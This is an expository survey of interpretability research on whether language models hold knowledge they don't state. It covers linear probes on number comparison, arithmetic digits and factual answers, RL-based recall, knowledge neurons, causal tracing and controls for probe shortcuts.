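Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, compared probes with written answers on which of two numbers is larger. They found that language models can compare two numbers without error when both are in the same notation, but make many mistakes on questions that mix notations, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?"

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral 7B, the best probe explained more than 99.8% of the variance on artificial questions, with a median error of 2.3% of the number's value. On numbers in scientific papers, it explained 51%, with a median error of 19%.

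The first result is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason as BERT's 98% in the 2019 experiments. An error of 2.3% on 570 is about 13, more than the difference between 570 and 580. The fit also depends on how the numbers are written. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the probe does worse on scientific papers because numbers play many roles there, and the model may represent those roles in different directions.

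They then trained a second kind of linear probe to predict which number is larger, using the hidden state at the end of the question. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the models' written answers, in percent. The prompt included one worked example. The middle column shows the models' accuracy after fine-tuning on number comparisons.

| Model | Written answer | Written answer after fine-tuning | Probe |
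|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 84.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 98.9 |

On average, the probes score 39 points higher than the original models but only 5 points higher than the fine-tuned ones. Much of the first gap may therefore come from training, since the probes trained on many comparisons and the original models had a single example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were. This explains why they scored about 50%, but it is little evidence of whether they had represented the numbers' sizes.

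A linear probe might also make the comparison itself. If the hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers a and b along separate directions, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other:

w · h = log₂ a − log₂ b.

The sign of the result shows which number is larger, even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they compared the values predicted by their first probes, accuracy fell to chance for numbers that differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better on such close numbers, so those models had presumably made the comparison. In the other three, it did about as well as a probe trained to predict the ratio of the two numbers, so either explanation is possible.

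Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models and a probe together, adding a small penalty for the probe's errors to the usual fine-tuning loss. The average accuracy of written answers rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although it fell slightly for Llama 3.1. Making the comparison easier to decode therefore seems to help a model answer correctly. The experiment doesn't show that the original models used the information, because the researchers did not alter the hidden states while a model was answering.

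### The right digit behind a wrong sum

A probe can sometimes recover the right answer to a sum that the model gets wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B sums such as 652 + 185 and probed its hidden state at the equals sign. They focused on the first digit of the answer, where most of the model's mistakes occur.

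One of their probes reads the digit from an angle, using the circular layout of digits described earlier. The researchers trained one such probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers, while an ordinary linear probe did poorly.

The model got the first digit wrong in half of these additions, so a probe that copied the model's answer would be only 50% accurate. A probe with 90% accuracy must have recovered the correct digit in at least 80% of the cases the model got wrong, even if it made no mistakes on the rest.

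Since the question contains both numbers, the probe could have learned to add them. Sun and colleagues tested this by using probes to decode the digits of the two numbers at layer 5. These probes were right 88% to 100% of the time, but probes for the sum still did poorly at that layer. A probe that could add the numbers whenever they were available should have succeeded there too. However, later layers may put the numbers into a form that is easier to add. The researchers cautiously conclude that the model has partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe learns to refine.

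They also predicted the model's mistakes, for instance by checking whether the two probes disagreed. Most of these detectors were right more than 90% of the time, and probes trained on plain additions were still about 85% accurate on steps of word problems. Correcting the mistakes was harder. One detector flagged 178 steps that were wrong, and asking the model to redo them corrected at most 21 (11.8%).

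### Answers that a model never gives

Factual questions are a cleaner test than sums because they don't contain the information needed to work out the answer. Gekhman and colleagues applied their definition of hidden knowledge to about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct one ranks higher.

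The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, each model gave its most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong.

They compared three external scores with one internal score. The first is the probability of the answer's tokens, and the second adjusts this for length. The third, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the "correct" option when asked to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the answer.

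The table shows three of these scores from Gemma for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW has an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
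| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Token probability ranks the correct answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively. Gemma produced "Volvo" in its samples, but never "Volvo Buses".

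The example is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it seems. Only the two correct answers repeat a word from the question, so a program that just looked for shared words would also score 1. The probe may have used more than this clue, but the example can't show whether it did.

Over all the questions, the probe beat the best external score for every model and relation. The average relative improvement was 40% (for example, a rise from 50% to 70% of pairs ordered correctly would be a 40% improvement). The improvement was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing it.

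In 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. This is unlikely to be luck, because the paper's counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 different candidate answers per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

However, the probe might recognise the style of a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to distinguish between answers rather than between easy and hard questions. The correct examples were the model's most likely answers and matched the wording of the reference answers. The wrong ones were sampled with more randomness than in the main test. The probe could therefore learn to favour conventional names, which could help it on the test because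 the correct answers the researchers added there also use the reference wording. Keeping the test facts out of the training data doesn't rule out this shortcut.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added to the candidates wherever it was missing. The probe therefore has limited practical use unless the model can first be made to produce the correct answer.

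### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can make models produce more of these answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. For each training question, the model generated several answers and another model marked them as right or wrong. Training made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

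The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the models. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers supplied by the dataset.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 7B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 49.4 | 51.8 | 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |
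| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 27% in relative terms across the three models and four tests. The average includes SimpleQA, where the base models rarely answered correctly and neither method helped much.

Yang and colleagues argue that the training uncovers facts the models already had. They removed every test question about a fact in the training data, so the training could not have supplied the answers to the remaining questions. They also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions where the model's first choice had been wrong, the trained model correctly answered about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65. It still correctly answered 6% to 13% of those with no correct samples.

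They also argue from repeated sampling. When the models could make 256 attempts at each question, the trained ones lost most of their advantage. This suggests that the original models could already produce many of the answers, but not that they had stored them, since with that many attempts many correct answers could be lucky guesses.

The improvement in first choices is better evidence, because the right answer to a particular question had to replace a wrong one. This improvement could still partly reflect better guessing. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning came within 2 points of reinforcement learning for all three models. PopQA's questions cover few relations, so both methods may have taught the models which answers are common, as OptiPrompt's training facts did. Such patterns are less likely to explain the gains that carried over from one dataset to another.

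For the training questions, it is less clear whether training uncovered facts or added them. The most useful were the roughly 18% that the model had not answered correctly in 128 attempts. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Some of the first correct answers may have come from suppressed knowledge, as Yang and colleagues believe. Others may have been lucky guesses, and rewarding a lucky guess teaches the model a new fact. The better results on test questions must have another cause, such as better retrieval. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that practice on one set of countries helped models retrieve the capitals of others.

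### Locating facts and editing them

None of these probes shows whether the model uses the information they find. Two other methods test this by changing the model's internal activity.

In 2021, Damai Dai and colleagues introduced knowledge neurons, which are single units in BERT's MLP sublayers that matter for a given fact. To find them, the method raises each neuron's activity from zero to its normal value and adds up the effects on the probability of the right answer. It keeps the neurons with large effects across several wordings of the question. Switching these neurons off made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

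The other method is causal tracing, which restores hidden states as described earlier. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used it on GPT models and found large effects in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They then changed the weights of an MLP sublayer in that region so that the model gave a new answer, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These successful edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

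In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where a fact is stored. If it does, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. They found almost no relationship between the size of these effects and the success of edits, which often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. Restoring a hidden state shows that it carries enough information to bring back the answer, but an edit can change the answer at other points in the model's computation.

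Causal tracing also has limited use for finding hidden knowledge. It measures how far the probability of an answer recovers, so it works best for facts that the model already gives correctly. For an answer that the model never gives, researchers can change the hidden state and see whether the answer appears.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses two linear probes, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model will choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. The method then adjusts the hidden state so that the two probes' predictions agree. If this corrects an answer, the later layers can use the information in its adjusted form. But a trained probe supplies the correct option, so the correction may include information that the probe learned in training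 and the model lacked.

### What the probe may add

The main objection to claims of hidden knowledge is that the probe may supply what the model lacks. It might do the last step of a calculation, such as comparing two numbers, or learn to recognise clues in the question or answer. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure detects memorised labels, but it can miss these shortcuts because they also work on new items.

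Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compare the probe with the model's output probabilities as well as with its written answer. They gave Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time. They then examined the margin,

m = score of "YES" − score of "NO".

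The model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above zero. It was above zero for every conclusion, but usually higher for the valid ones. A randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than an invalid one 89% of the time. A linear probe on the hidden states, tested on forms of argument absent from its training data, ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time. Moving the threshold from zero to a better value raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin ranked 98% of pairs correctly and the probe 99%.

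Most of the hidden information in this experiment was therefore already in the output probabilities. The same may be true of Llama 2 and Mistral when they kept naming the second number. Comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers would test this without a probe.

But a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compare the scores of different answers to the same question, and raising all of those scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more relevant. When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. Testing the same features on Gekhman and colleagues' candidate answers would show how much their probe depends on the style of the answers.

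To exclude clues of this kind, Villuri and colleagues also used a task in which the model judged whether a proposed final position was right for an ant moving on a grid. Every wrong position was the correct one for another path, and a probe that received only the position scored at chance. On short paths, the hidden-state probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the output margin 59%, so the hidden states contained some information that the margin did not reflect. On long paths, both were close to chance, which suggests that the probe could not trace the path by itself.

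Another control is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, probes using the other model's states usually did about as well. This could reflect how hard the questions are, since the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions.

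Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% in predicting whether it would be right on factual questions, but no advantage on mathematics. They thus seem to contain a little information about the model's own recall that another model can't provide. The result doesn't show whether they contain the right answer itself. The same control could show whether Sun and colleagues' error detectors depend on anything specific to Gemma or only on which sums are hard.

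A more direct control would use the training data. *LUMOS* (2026) argues that studies of both written answers and hidden states rarely check what the model's training data contained. Oji and colleagues controlled for this with facts in Persian by removing sentences from the training text. For the Volvo B58, researchers could train one model on text that includes sentences mentioning the bus and another on the same text without them, then fit the same kind of probe to each. If both probes ranked "Volvo Buses" first, the ranking would depend little on a stored fact about the bus. If only the first model's probe did, it would be detecting something the model had learned from those sentences.
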